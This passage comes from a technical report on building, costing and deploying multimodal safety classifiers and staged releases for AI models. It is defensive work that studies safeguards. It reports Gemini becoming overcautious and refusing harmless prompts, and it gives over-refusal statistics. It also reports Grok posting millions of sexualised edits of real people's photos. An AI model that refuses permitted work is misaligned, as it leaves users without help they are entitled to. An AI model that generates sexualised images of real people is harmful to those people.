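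4. They repeated the process until the data set stopped shrinking or the classifier stopped improving.

The new classifier's vote counted for more with each round. This makes sense if the classifier is improving, but it could also preserve its consistent mistakes. The most convincing result therefore comes from a separate set of 2,863 images labelled by people. The classifier was right on 91.3 percent of them, compared with less than 80 percent for GPT-4o.

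The mix of training examples also matters. *SingGuard* (2026) tested classifiers on images with no accompanying text. Llama Guard 3 Vision, which Meta trained for conversations about images, had an F1 score of 0.25 out of 100 for detecting weapons and 18.75 for violence. SingGuard's own 4B model averaged 91.4 across the image tests. The study concludes that training data should include a balanced set of standalone images as well as images paired with text.

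### Labelling each medium and the combination

Giving a picture and its caption a single "unsafe" label can mistrain a classifier. *ShieldCLIP* (Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this would happen in its own data. The team took 195,000 ordinary photos with captions, used a language model to rewrite each caption around a harmful concept, and used an image generator to illustrate the result. Earlier work, including the team's own, had labelled everything produced this way as unsafe.

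This time the team labelled the captions and images separately. A language model judged the captions, and an image counted as unsafe if either of two image classifiers flagged it.

| Generated caption | Generated image | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 52.3% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 30.5% |
| Safe | Unsafe | 8.4% |
| Safe | Safe | 8.8% |

In 47.7 percent of the pairs, a single unsafe label would have been wrong for the caption, the image or both. A caption about fraud, for example, may produce a picture of an ordinary office. A classifier trained on that pair with one unsafe label might start to flag pictures of offices.

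The separate labels are not perfect either. When people checked 1,000 pairs, they agreed with 86 percent of the caption labels and 81 percent of the image labels. A team that labels its data automatically should have people review a sample, especially the near misses.

ShieldCLIP is a modified version of CLIP rather than a filter. CLIP is an encoder that represents text and images in the same vector space, and some image generators use it to process prompts. ShieldCLIP's training moves the vectors for unsafe content towards those of a safe counterpart and keeps the vectors for safe content where they were. If only the text or only the image in a pair is unsafe, only that item's vector moves.

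Replacing the original encoder in the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ShieldCLIP cut the rate of harmful pictures on a public set of risky prompts from 38.1 percent to 3.5 percent. With Poppi and colleagues' earlier encoder, which used one label for each pair, the rate was 21.8 percent. The same two classifiers labelled the training images and detected the harmful pictures, so the true improvement could be smaller. The team also used other classifiers and human judges.

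Separate labels for the text and the image still can't express harm that comes from combining them. *OMNIGUARD* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the sentence "I want to fly" with a photo of a person standing on a rooftop. Each is harmless alone, but together they suggest that someone may be suicidal. A third label, for the combination, covers this case and the reverse, in which a harmful image is part of an acceptable request.

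| Message | Text label | Image label | Combined label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What went wrong here?" with notes from a school experiment | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| "What went wrong here?" with a forbidden procedure written out | Allowed | Violating | Violating |
| "I want to fly" with a person on a rooftop | Allowed | Allowed | Needs a response to suicide risk |
| "How do I report this?" with a threatening letter the user received | Allowed | Violating | Allowed |

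The prompt filter should act on the combined label. The separate labels help the classifier learn which part caused the problem, and they let the team measure its recall for each medium.

### Training with explanations and difficult cases

OmniGuard and GuardReasoner-Omni are families of classifiers that accept text, images, audio and video. Both come in 3B and 7B sizes and output an explanation with each verdict.

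Zhu, Wen and colleagues trained OmniGuard on more than 210,000 examples, starting from Qwen2.5-Omni, a general model that already accepted all four media. Larger models received each example with its correct label and wrote an explanation of it. Training then minimised the sum of three losses:

L = L_cls + L_cat + L_critique.

These penalise a wrong verdict of safe or unsafe, wrong categories of violation, and an explanation that differs from the larger model's.

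The explanations raised the 7B model's F1 score slightly compared with training on labels alone, from 75.7 to 77.2 for text, 74.0 to 75.2 for images, 79.8 to 81.4 for video and 63.7 to 65.8 for audio. Each comparison seems to rest on one training run, so the smallest gains may be due to chance. The explanations mattered more for combined harm. Label-only training made the model less accurate than the untrained version on harmful questions about videos and on a test that combined text with audio, while training with explanations made it more accurate on both.

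OmniGuard also had the least training data for combined harm. Only 2,240 of its examples, about 1 percent, combined two media, and all of these paired text with images. Zhu, Wen and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of public data. A developer with its own users and testers may be able to collect more.

GuardReasoner-Omni was trained in two stages on 181,000 examples. In the first stage, the model learned from explanations that larger models had written and checked. The researchers then ran it several times on each example and kept only the examples it got right on some attempts and wrong on others, which are likely to be close to the boundary between allowed and forbidden. In the second stage, they trained the model on these examples, rewarding correct verdicts on the user's prompt and on the answer, and penalising long explanations when both verdicts were right.

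The second stage raised the 7B model's F1 score by only about one point for both prompts and answers. The stage's selection rule also leaves out examples that the model always gets wrong. If these include a type of violation that the model can't recognise, the team needs to find more examples of that type and return to the first stage.

The table compares average F1 scores for harmful prompts. GuardReasoner-VL is an earlier classifier for text and images, and Qwen3-Omni is a general model without special safety training.

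| Medium | GuardReasoner-Omni 7B | GuardReasoner-VL 7B | Llama Guard 4 | Qwen3-Omni 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 82.0 | 80.0 | 62.8 | 76.9 |
| Images | 92.4 | 76.1 | 38.8 | 47.4 |
| Video | 81.2 | 69.0 | 52.7 | 45.4 |
| Audio | 86.0 | – | – | 83.6 |

GuardReasoner-Omni had an advantage in these tests because four of the five image tests came from data sets that also supplied some of its training examples. It led GuardReasoner-VL by 6 and 12 points on two video tests that were not among its listed training sources. A team's own users' content will also differ from the training data, so the team should expect results closer to those on these two video tests.

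The audio average is even less informative. GuardReasoner-Omni scored almost 100 on two sets of spoken attacks, but so did Qwen3-Omni, so these tests were easy. On MuTox, a collection of recorded speech labelled for toxicity, GuardReasoner-Omni scored 45.4 and Qwen3-Omni scored 35.2.

### Testing on a medium left out of training

A team will never have examples of every violation in every medium, so it needs to know how well a classifier performs on cases it was not trained on. Zhu, Wen and colleagues measured this by training versions of OmniGuard on three media and testing each on the fourth.

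The results are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and so ignore harmless items that the classifier correctly lets through. Accuracy counts those items, so a filter can look accurate without catching anything. In three image tests, Llama Guard 3 Vision labelled every picture as safe. Its average accuracy was 64.2 percent because most of the pictures were safe, but its F1 score was 0.

| Medium tested | F1 with this medium in training | F1 with this medium left out |
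|---|---|---|
| Text | 88.1 | 84.7 |
| Images | 78.3 | 76.8 |
| Video | 78.9 | 76.6 |
| Audio | 64.6 | 65.1 |
| Published average | 81.8 | 79.4 |
| Average of all four rows | 77.5 | 75.8 |

The published averages match only the text, image and video rows. Including audio lowers both but leaves the gap at about two points. The F1 and accuracy scores in the text row may also be reversed, since the finished model had an F1 of 77.2 and an accuracy of 88.0 on text, but the drop is about three points either way.

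Zhu, Wen and colleagues conclude that the classifier learned to recognise harmful meaning regardless of the medium. The image result is good evidence for this. The underlying model had an F1 of 56.3 on images before any safety training, and training without image examples raised it to 76.8, which suggests that much of the training carried over to images.

But the media left out were not completely new. Qwen2.5-Omni could already interpret pictures and sound, and images have a lot in common with video. Many of the audio examples were also text requests converted to speech with a synthesiser, and these requests came from the same collection as much of the text data. So when the team left out either text or audio, the classifier still trained on some of the same requests in the other form.

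This helps explain the audio score of about 65, which is close to the average of the finished 7B model's 87.8 on requests read aloud by a synthesiser and its 43.7 on MuTox. Part of the gap arises because MuTox has a smaller share of violating clips, so the same rate of false alarms lowers F1 more. Still, OmniGuard and GuardReasoner-Omni both scored low on MuTox, which suggests that accepting sound directly does not make a classifier good at judging how people speak. Neither study tested copied voices, for which a team would need a dedicated classifier like GPT-4o's.

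A team running its own version of the test should keep every form of a test request out of the training data, so that the classifier does not train on the typed version of a recording it will later judge. The team should also report separate scores for converted text and for harm that exists only in the new medium.

### Setting the threshold

The last step is to choose the score at which the filter acts. If a classifier outputs "safe" or "unsafe", the probability it assigns to the word "unsafe" can serve as the score.

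The best setting may differ between the layer that checks prompts and the one that checks answers. Qwen3Guard, a text classifier from Alibaba, has a strict setting that flags borderline content and a loose one that lets it through. In the tests by Zhu, Liu and colleagues, the 8B version scored higher on prompts with the loose setting (an F1 of 84.2, against 76.8 with the strict one) but higher on answers with the strict setting (78.8, against 76.3 with the loose one).

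F1 is a poor guide for choosing the threshold if the test set has a much higher share of violations than real traffic. The figures below are for an imaginary image classifier.

| Threshold | Recall | Harmless images flagged | F1 if half the images violate the policy | F1 if 1% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 96% | 8% | 94 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 90% | 3% | 93 | 37 |
| 0.8 | 70% | 0.5% | 82 | 64 |

The threshold of 0.3 has the highest F1 on the balanced test set but the lowest in realistic traffic. Choosing 0.8 for its F1 in traffic would also be a mistake if the classifier screens for weapons, because F1 weights misses and false alarms equally. A better method is to decide the largest share of harmless requests the team will accept flagging, then choose the lowest threshold that stays within that limit. If recall is still too low, the team needs a better classifier or another layer of safeguards.

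Each medium needs its own threshold, even if the team converts it to text. Recognition errors can lower the score of a violating page, so a threshold chosen for typed requests may be too high for photographed ones. The team also has to recheck these thresholds whenever the classifier changes. OpenAI warns customers of its moderation service that it plans to keep upgrading the model behind it, so rules that depend on particular scores may need recalibrating.

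### What available tools cover

Many teams will start with an existing service or an open classifier. OpenAI's free moderation service for developers originally accepted only text. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* announced a replacement built on GPT-4o that also accepts images. The model's reference page, *omni-moderation*, lists audio and video as unsupported.

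Even for images, the service covers only 6 of its 13 categories, according to OpenAI's guide for developers.

| Category | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Violence, including graphic violence | Yes | Yes |
| Self-harm, including intent and instructions | Yes | Yes |
| Sexual content | Yes | Yes |
| Sexual content involving minors | Yes | No |
| Hate, including threats | Yes | No |
| Harassment, including threats | Yes | No |
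| Instructions for illicit acts, including violent ones | Yes | No |

An image sent without text gets a score of 0 in the unsupported categories because the service does not check images for those categories. A developer could easily mistake the 0 for a finding that the image is safe. Each result includes a field listing which inputs the score applies to, and software should read this field before treating a low score as a pass.

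OpenAI limits its separate image classifier for child abuse material to approved organisations and tells developers not to send suspected material to the general service.

Meta's Llama Guard models are open, so developers can run and retrain them. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard* describes the 1B and 8B versions of Llama Guard 3 as text-only classifiers that cover eight languages and 14 categories, from violent crimes to the abuse of code-running tools. Llama Guard 3 Vision added images, and in April 2025 Meta released Llama Guard 4, a single classifier for text and images. *SalamahBench* (2026) reports that Meta trained Llama Guard 4 on data from both earlier models, plus examples with several images or in other languages. Llama Guard 4 classifies both prompts and answers and names the category of any violation.

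A classifier that accepts images may still judge them poorly. Llama Guard 4 averaged 38.8 on images in tests by Zhu, Liu and colleagues, and scored well below 70 in most image categories in SingGuard's tests. Both comparisons come from teams presenting rival classifiers, but the scores are low enough that developers should test Llama Guard 4 on their own images before relying on it.

Few open classifiers go beyond text and images. Of the 23 models that Zhu, Liu and colleagues compared, 12 accept only text, three accept only video, and five handle images but not sound. The remaining three, Qwen3-Omni and the two sizes of GuardReasoner-Omni, accept all four media. The newer *PGuard* (2026) was tested on text and on text with images. Its image tests include jailbreaks, but its main tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, WMDP and SOSBench, consist of written questions. A team whose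 model has reached a capability threshold will therefore probably have to build its own image tests for weapons.

Because of these gaps, converting media to text is still useful for a team that has a multimodal classifier. If a developer sends the notebook photo and the question "what went wrong here?" to OpenAI's moderation service, the score for illicit instructions depends only on the question. The developer can fix this by running text recognition on the photo and sending the recognised words with the question. A sketch with no words would still get through. To catch it, the developer needs a classifier trained on such pictures or a check on the model's answer.

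## What multimodal classifiers cost to build and run

A team that builds its own multimodal classifier pays for training data and for computing power every time the classifier runs. The classifier also makes users wait longer for answers and blocks some of their harmless requests.

### Data and expert labelling

Language models can cheaply write most of the text examples for a constitutional classifier, but skilled attackers cost more. In an early test of its classifiers, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak and paid $95,000 in total. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers spent about 4,700 hours on their attempts, so the payments averaged around $20 an hour. Experts in chemistry or biology would probably charge far more for guaranteed work.

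Photographs and recordings usually need more human labelling. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, built a test set of 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, many with images. Two researchers labelled every post and a third settled disagreements, which required more than 8,000 judgments in total. Automatic labels are cheaper but less reliable, as the human check of the ShieldCLIP data showed.

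A rough estimate of the labelling bill is

cost = N × k × t × w,

where N is the number of items, k the number of people who label each one, t the hours each person spends on an item and w the hourly wage. Suppose 4,000 laboratory images each need two experts, who take three minutes per image and charge $100 an hour. The bill is 4,000 × 2 × 0.05 × 100, or $40,000. The time and wage here are assumptions, and a team can replace them with figures from a small pilot.

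Borderline items cost more to label because people disagree about them. Majumdar and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.81 for the labels on the full set. When two of the researchers judged which of two AI models had made the better decision on posts where the models disagreed, their kappa was only 0.27. A classifier needs many borderline items in its training data, so a team should budget for more than two opinions on each.

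Kang, Fang and Li (2026) point out in *AudioGuard* that a single model for judging recordings needs examples labeled for both the sounds and the meaning of the words, and that these are expensive to collect. They instead use one small classifier to detect children's voices, celebrities' voices and sounds such as gunfire, and speech recognition with a text classifier to handle the words. They trained the text classifier only on English labels, but it still did better than the untrained model in all 17 languages they tested.

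Other teams cut labelling costs by using fewer labels. A filter that checks an answer as the model writes it could in principle use a label for every token. *PGuard*, which describes a classifier built into the main model, calls this too expensive and labels longer segments of each answer instead. The probe that Cunningham and colleagues trained on Claude's internal activity needed only about a quarter of their training examples, and adding more did not improve it.

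### Disturbing and illegal material

Labelling exposes people to the material the classifier is supposed to block. Reviewers judged about 1,200 of the 4,000 Bluesky posts unsafe, and at least two people had to look at each of those. The categories included pornography, self-harm and graphic violence. People who do this work full time see far more. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the job had damaged their mental health. A team can reduce the harm by blurring images until the reviewer needs the detail, limiting hours and paying for counselling, but each of these measures raises the cost per label.

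Possessing or making images of child abuse is a crime in both the United Kingdom and the United States, and the law covers realistic computer-generated images as well as photographs. OpenAI tested its image model in other policy areas by asking for forbidden pictures, but a developer that did the same for child abuse material could break the law if the model complied.

In November 2025, the UK government proposed an exemption that would let it authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test whether models can generate child sexual abuse material. US federal law had no general exemption for such testing at the time. Before collecting or generating any test material, a team needs legal advice on the current rules in each country where it works.

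A developer can avoid holding the material by using a specialist's tools, as OpenAI does with Thorn's classifier. Another option is to detect the parts of a violation separately. AudioGuard can block a recording when

s_child ≥ τ₁ and c_sexual ≥ τ₂,

where s_child is the sound classifier's score for a child's voice, c_sexual is the text classifier's score for sexual content, and τ₁ and τ₂ are thresholds. A team could train the first classifier on ordinary children's speech and the second on text about adults, without any examples of the combination. Testing the complete rule is harder, because a realistic test recording would contain the combination and might itself be illegal.

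### Computing power

Anthropic has published the clearest figures on how much computation classifiers add. The classifiers that Sharma and colleagues described in 2025 increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 percent and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a newer system adds about 1 percent and has a refusal rate of 0.05 percent.

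Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs, starting with their own version of the older system. The table shows how much computing each design used relative to that system, and the share of live traffic it refused.

| Design | Relative cost | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that judges prompt and answer together | 150 | 0.038% |
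| Small classifier, then a larger one for suspicious exchanges | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier for suspicious exchanges | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The overhead figures are consistent with Anthropic's summary, since 3.5 percent of the original 23.7 percent is about 0.8 percent. The improvement in refusals is smaller than the fall from 0.38 to 0.05 percent suggests. The older design refused only 0.073 percent of traffic in this comparison, and two of the alternatives refused less than the final system. The 0.38 percent figure also came from a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals.

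A classifier's percentage overhead depends on the model it protects. Anthropic calculated the 1 percent overhead for traffic to Claude Opus 4, although it tested the final system on the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same classifier would probably add a larger percentage to the cost of running a cheaper model.

Anthropic measured overhead and refusals across all its traffic, so none of these figures shows how much comes from checking images or sound. When it launched the Opus 4 safeguards, it described the overhead only as "moderate", without giving a number. The comparison above also leaves out the cost of building the classifiers.

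Images will probably add more computation to a separate classifier than to a probe, because the classifier has to process each image again after the main model has done so. A probe reuses the main model's processing, so an image would add very little. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need roughly 8 billion, or about 21,000 times as many.

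Earlier work by Anthropic in 2025 had a similar result. A classifier that reused the main model's computations and added only one layer slightly outperformed a separate classifier that had an overhead of about 25 percent. But that comparison used a fixed set of attacks, and attackers who knew about the new design might have done better against it.

*PGuard* uses the same idea in a system that accepts text and images. It adds between 0.82 and 2.26 percent to the response time of a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters. This overall range does not separate image requests from text requests. Most of the extra time is spent processing the user's prompt, which an image makes much longer, so a team should time the two kinds of request separately.

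### Delay

Some classifiers write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, which takes time. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) tested whether the reasoning is worth the extra time. Na built ResponseGuard, a 2-billion-parameter classifier that processes the request, the answer and any image in one pass and outputs only a score. Na compared it with GuardReasoner-VL, which has 3 billion parameters and writes about 238 tokens per verdict.

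On the same type of graphics processor, ResponseGuard took 67.6 milliseconds and GuardReasoner-VL took 10.12 seconds, about 150 times as long. An image adds 88 milliseconds, which brings ResponseGuard's time to about 156 milliseconds. If the image delays both classifiers equally, GuardReasoner-VL takes about 65 times as long as ResponseGuard.

ResponseGuard was slightly better at judging answers (average F1 score of 77.3 against 76.6) but worse at judging prompts (75.9 against 78.7). Most of the gap on prompts came from images. Its mean precision fell from 81.7 percent on text to 67.7 percent on images, meaning that about 32 percent of its alarms on images were false. Recall fell less, from 87.1 to 81.9 percent.

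Slower reasoning might not fix this. GuardReasoner-VL's internal activity also separated harmful from harmless content less clearly for images than for text, and only about 6 percent of its attention was on the image when it gave its verdict. Na suspects the cause is the image encoders, which both teams left unchanged during training, but did not test a version with a retrained encoder. If Na is right, a better encoder would help more than longer reasoning.

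Checking sound takes longer than ResponseGuard's checks of text and images. AudioGuard took an average of 1.42 seconds per recording, compared with 2.54 seconds for GPT-Audio and 3.25 seconds for Gemini 3. It was also more accurate, at 87 percent across seven tests, compared with 67 percent for GPT-Audio and 74 percent for Gemini 3. The timing comparison somewhat favours AudioGuard because it ran on a local machine, while the other two models' times include sending data to their developers' servers.

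### Delay per image and price per model

Majumdar and colleagues also measured the time and cost of moderating the Bluesky posts with general models. The table shows results with the full moderation policy in the prompt. The F1 scores are for 1,000 randomly chosen posts, of which people judged 27 unsafe.

| Model | Text only | Text and one image | Text and several images | Price for 4,000 posts | F1 |
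|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.87 s | 1.23 s | 1.35 s | Run locally | 0.52 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 1.71 s | 2.23 s | 2.45 s | Run locally | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.45 s | 2.51 s | 3.24 s | $62.65 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.76 s | 6.41 s | 8.29 s | $40.68 | 0.60 |

For the open models, the first image added more time than each later one. With Gemini and GPT, which the researchers used over the internet, the time rose steadily with the number of images. The open models processed posts in batches of 50, so their times are probably a better guide to the computing power needed than to how long one user would wait.

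Reasoning added more time than images did. An older Qwen model took 0.34 seconds for a post with text and one image, while the version that reasons before answering took 3.22 seconds. This supports Na's result with a different set of models, although the gap here was about tenfold.

Gemini cost about 1 cent per post, and GPT, which was less accurate, cost about 1.6 cents. These prices include text-only posts, so a set made up entirely of images would probably cost more. The cheapest model in the video moderation study by Levi and colleagues cost about 2 cents per video.

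The length of the policy also affects the cost. Giving GPT only the names and short definitions of the categories cost $17, a little over a quarter of the price with the full policy. But the detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged and brought their decisions closer to those of the human reviewers. Replacing the detailed rules with examples of past decisions made Gemini and GPT about three times as expensive and did not improve on the best results from written rules.

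### Wrongly blocked requests

A low refusal rate across all traffic can hide a high rate for some users, such as chemists. The overall rate also depends on how much the policy covers. Sharma and colleagues reported a 0.38-point increase in refusals for a classifier that covered only chemical weapons. A version built by the same method for a broader weapons policy refused about 1.74 percent of traffic.

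False alarms are more common on difficult multimodal requests. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for models that generate video with sound, tested classifiers on 550 harmless multimodal inputs. GuardReasoner-Omni wrongly flagged 24 percent of them, Qwen3-Omni about 10 percent, and PerceptGuard, the study's own classifier, 8.6 percent.

The versions of *PGuard* blocked few questions about ordinary images, averaging 0.11 to 0.60 percent across three public sets of harmless image questions. They blocked 3.69 to 5.05 percent of typed questions from two other sets. The difference doesn't show that images are easier to judge, because one of the text sets consists of real conversations, which are messier than the prepared image questions and may include some genuine violations.

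As in long voice calls, false alarms add up when a classifier checks the same answer repeatedly. Na ran ResponseGuard after every sentence, at a setting chosen to catch harm early. It stopped 95 percent of harmful answers before they finished, but also interrupted 28.5 percent of harmless ones. Few commercial products could accept that, so a classifier's speed is useful only if the threshold for stopping an answer can be much stricter.

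A specialised classifier may cost less to run than a general model but still be poor value if it flags too many safe posts. Majumdar and colleagues tested Llama Guard 4 on 1,000 posts from verified organisations, none of which human reviewers considered unsafe. It flagged about 15 percent of them under its own policy and 4 percent under Bluesky's. Gemini and GPT flagged none when given the full policy.

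### False alarms in a million images

Suppose users upload a million images a day and 1 in 10,000 breaks the policy. Suppose also that a classifier catches 90 percent of the violating images and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones.

Suppose a classifier screens a million images, 100 of which are violations, and catches 90 of those. It also flags 1 percent of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 false alarms. Its precision is 90 out of 10,089, or about 0.9 percent, so a reviewer would look at about 111 harmless images for every real violation caught.

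If each review takes 30 seconds, reviewing the alarms takes 84 hours a day, or between ten and eleven people working eight-hour shifts. Blocking every flagged image without review would save their wages but inconvenience up to 10,000 harmless users a day. Raising recall to 100 percent would catch only ten more images. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1 percent would remove about 9,000 false alarms.

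### A cheap check before a strong one

A developer can cut both the bill and the false alarms by running a cheap check on everything and a stronger one only on what the first check flags. The average computing cost per request is

cost = c₁ + q × c₂,

where c₁ is the cost of the first check, c₂ the cost of the second, and q the share of requests that go on to the second.

Anthropic's results fit this formula well. In its first two-stage system, the first classifier cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10 percent of traffic to it. The average cost was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the cost of running the second classifier on everything. The probe in the final system costs almost nothing and passes on 5.5 percent of traffic, so the average cost falls to about 0.055. That is roughly an eighth of the previous cost, which matches the reduction that Cunningham and colleagues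 report.

The table applies the formula to the million images. It assumes that the cheap check costs a hundredth of a cent per image and the strong check costs 1 cent, which is close to Gemini's price per Bluesky post. The strong check catches 95 percent of the violating images it receives and would wrongly flag 1,000 harmless images if it checked the full million. The two checks tend to make mistakes on the same harmless images, so the table assumes that 500 of those 1,000 reach the strong check under the cheap check's first setting and 800 under its looser one.

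| Arrangement | Violations caught, out of 100 | Harmless images flagged | Daily computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap check alone | 90 | 9,999 | $100 |
| Strong check on every image | 95 | 1,000 | $10,000 |
| Cheap check, then strong check | 86 | 500 | $201 |
| Looser cheap check, then strong check | 93 | 800 | $601 |

In the last row, the cheap check catches 98 percent of violations and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless images. This version costs three times as much as the stricter two-stage version, but it recovers most of the lost recall and costs 6 percent as much as using the strong check on everything. More false alarms are acceptable in the first check because flagged images go to the strong check instead of being refused. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for biology, in which a fast classifier detects the topic and a more expensive check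 examines anything related to it.

The second check cannot catch a violation that the first one misses. If the lightweight first check processes only text, a photographed sketch with no words will never reach the stronger classifier. The first check therefore has to cover every medium. A probe inside the main model is a good candidate because the model already processes the images and the probe adds almost no computation, but the team still has to train and test the probe on images.

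Two-stage checking also concentrates the delay on a few users. If every image takes 0.16 seconds and the 1 percent that the first check flags take another 10 seconds, the average delay is 0.26 seconds. But nearly everyone who waits the extra 10 seconds is harmless, since over 99 percent of the flagged images in this example are false alarms.

Images may go to the second check more often than text, so a budget based on text traffic could be too small. ResponseGuard was less confident about images, with a mean confidence of 0.84 against 0.90 for text. Low confidence is a useful reason for a second check, because when Na set aside the half of all cases where ResponseGuard was least confident, its error rate fell from 17.2 to 5.5 percent. If the first check sends on 5 percent of text messages but 20 percent of images, the second check will cost four times as much per image as per text message,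 even before counting the extra time it needs to process a picture.

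## Deciding what to release, and when

A new modality is often ready before its safeguards are. A model can learn to speak or interpret photographs months before the team has collected the examples it needs to train a multimodal classifier. The developer can then delay the launch, give access to a small group, launch without the riskiest features, or launch everything and fix problems as they appear.

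### What speaks for each choice

| Choice | Main advantage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Delay the launch | No outsider can misuse the new ability | Harmless users wait, and the team learns only from its own tests |
| Release to a small group | Real use reveals problems that tests missed, with few people exposed | Selected users rarely behave like attackers |
| Release with features removed | Most users get most of the benefit | Some people need exactly the feature that is missing |
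| Release and patch | Fastest, and real attacks supply training data | People suffer harm before the patch arrives |

Much depends on how quickly the harm happens compared with how quickly the developer can respond. A rough estimate is

harmful outputs before the fix = r × (t_notice + t_fix),

where r is the number of harmful outputs a day, t_notice the days until the team notices the problem and t_fix the days it needs to fix it. On Anthropic's assumption that a novice would need weeks or months of help to build a biological weapon, a fix within a few days could interrupt the project. A sexualised picture of a real person does its harm as soon as somebody posts it. Release and patch is much easier to defend in the first case than in the second.

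Patching also requires control over the model. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can change the filters for everyone at once. If it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), it can't change copies people have already downloaded.

### Small groups before GPT-4V

OpenAI finished training GPT-4V in 2022 but didn't launch it publicly until September 2023. In March 2023, Be My Eyes, which makes tools for blind people and people with low vision, got early access. Nearly 200 of its users tested descriptions of their photos until early August. By September the group had grown to 16,000 people, who asked for about 25,000 descriptions a day. More than 1,000 other testers used the model over three months.

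OpenAI learned from these releases what people would ask for. About 20 percent of the prompts it sampled from the second group asked for general explanations or descriptions, such as "who is this?" Looking more closely, it found requests for medical diagnoses and several privacy problems, and used these findings to improve its tests and safeguards. In its own tests, OpenAI got the model to refuse more than 98 percent of requests to identify people.

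That refusal took away something the blind testers badly wanted. They asked OpenAI to let the model describe the faces of people they met, which sighted people can see for themselves. When OpenAI published its report, it was still designing a way to describe faces without naming anyone. Removing a feature can therefore do the most harm to the people with the best reasons for using it.

A small release is also a weak test for rare misuse. Suppose one request in 100,000 is an attempt at serious misuse. At 25,000 requests a day, the team would see one about every four days. The original 200 testers, at the same rate of use, would make about 310 requests a day, so the team would wait most of a year to see one. The wait would probably be even longer, because people who sign up for help reading menus are unlikely to be attackers. This is why OpenAI also asked outside experts to attack the model.

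### GPT-4o's staggered launch

OpenAI increased the number of outside testers as GPT-4o and its safeguards developed. The table shows the four phases, which ran from early March to late June 2024.

| Phase | Testers | What the model accepted | What it produced | State of the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Sound, text | Sound, text | Early model, still in development |
| 2 | 30 | Sound, images, text | Sound, text | Early safeguards |
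| 3 | 65 | Sound, images, text | Sound, images, text | Improved safeguards |
| 4 | 65 | Sound, video | Sound | Near-final model in the real iPhone app |

OpenAI began with ten testers and an unfinished model, so their findings could still change the design. OpenAI turned the testers' attacks into measurable tests and sometimes used them to generate training data. In the last phase, testers tried the product as users would experience it, in live conversations with many turns.

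OpenAI released GPT-4o's text and image abilities in May 2024 and demonstrated its voice mode at the same event. It had planned to release the voice mode to a small group in late June but postponed this by a month. It said it was improving the model's ability to detect and refuse some content and preparing its servers for millions of users. The first paying users got the voice mode on 30 July, with preset voices only, and most other paying users got it in late September. Because the company gave both reasons, outsiders can't tell how much of the delay was due to safety.

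In July 2024, The Washington Post reported complaints from employees that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet the May launch date. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but accepted that the launch had been stressful. These tests were separate from the voice tests, so the long schedule for voice testing doesn't settle the dispute.

GPT-4o could already produce images in the third phase, but OpenAI did not offer this to users until March 2025. Developers can therefore train one model for several modalities and release each when its own safeguards are ready. OpenAI also treated release channels separately. Outside testers were still testing the version of GPT-4o for developers in August, after the first ChatGPT users had received the voice mode.

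### Abilities that developers held back

Voice Engine, the synthesiser OpenAI used in its GPT-4o tests, can copy a person's voice from a 15-second recording. OpenAI announced it in March 2024 but limited it to a small group of partners because of the risk of impersonation. Custom voices for GPT-Live-1 still need OpenAI's approval.

In June 2023, Meta published a paper and sample recordings for its speech model Voicebox but withheld the model and its code, citing the potential for misuse. Withholding a model avoids the problem of recalling published weights, but it also keeps outside researchers from testing possible safeguards on it.

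Google has held back individual features, such as editing speech in uploaded video with Gemini Omni Flash. In February 2024, about three weeks after Gemini began generating pictures, Google also had to stop it from depicting people, because it had produced historical scenes with obvious errors, such as Black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms from the Second World War.

Google blamed tuning that was meant to show a range of people but did not account for requests where this made no sense. The model had also become so cautious that it refused some harmless prompts. Critics such as Elon Musk saw political bias instead. The pictures were a failure of accuracy more than of misuse prevention, but the case illustrates how a hasty launch can lead to the loss of a feature for months. Google had offered pictures of people for three weeks, and it started to bring them back in late August, after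 six months without them.

### Grok's image editing

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used the release-and-patch approach with far worse results. Its chatbot Grok has a public account on the social network X, where users can ask it questions. According to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*, a new image feature launched there on 29 December 2025. Users could have Grok edit photos of real people with short instructions, such as a request to put a woman in a bikini, and Grok posted the results publicly.

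Use of Grok's image generation rose sharply after Elon Musk shared a generated picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

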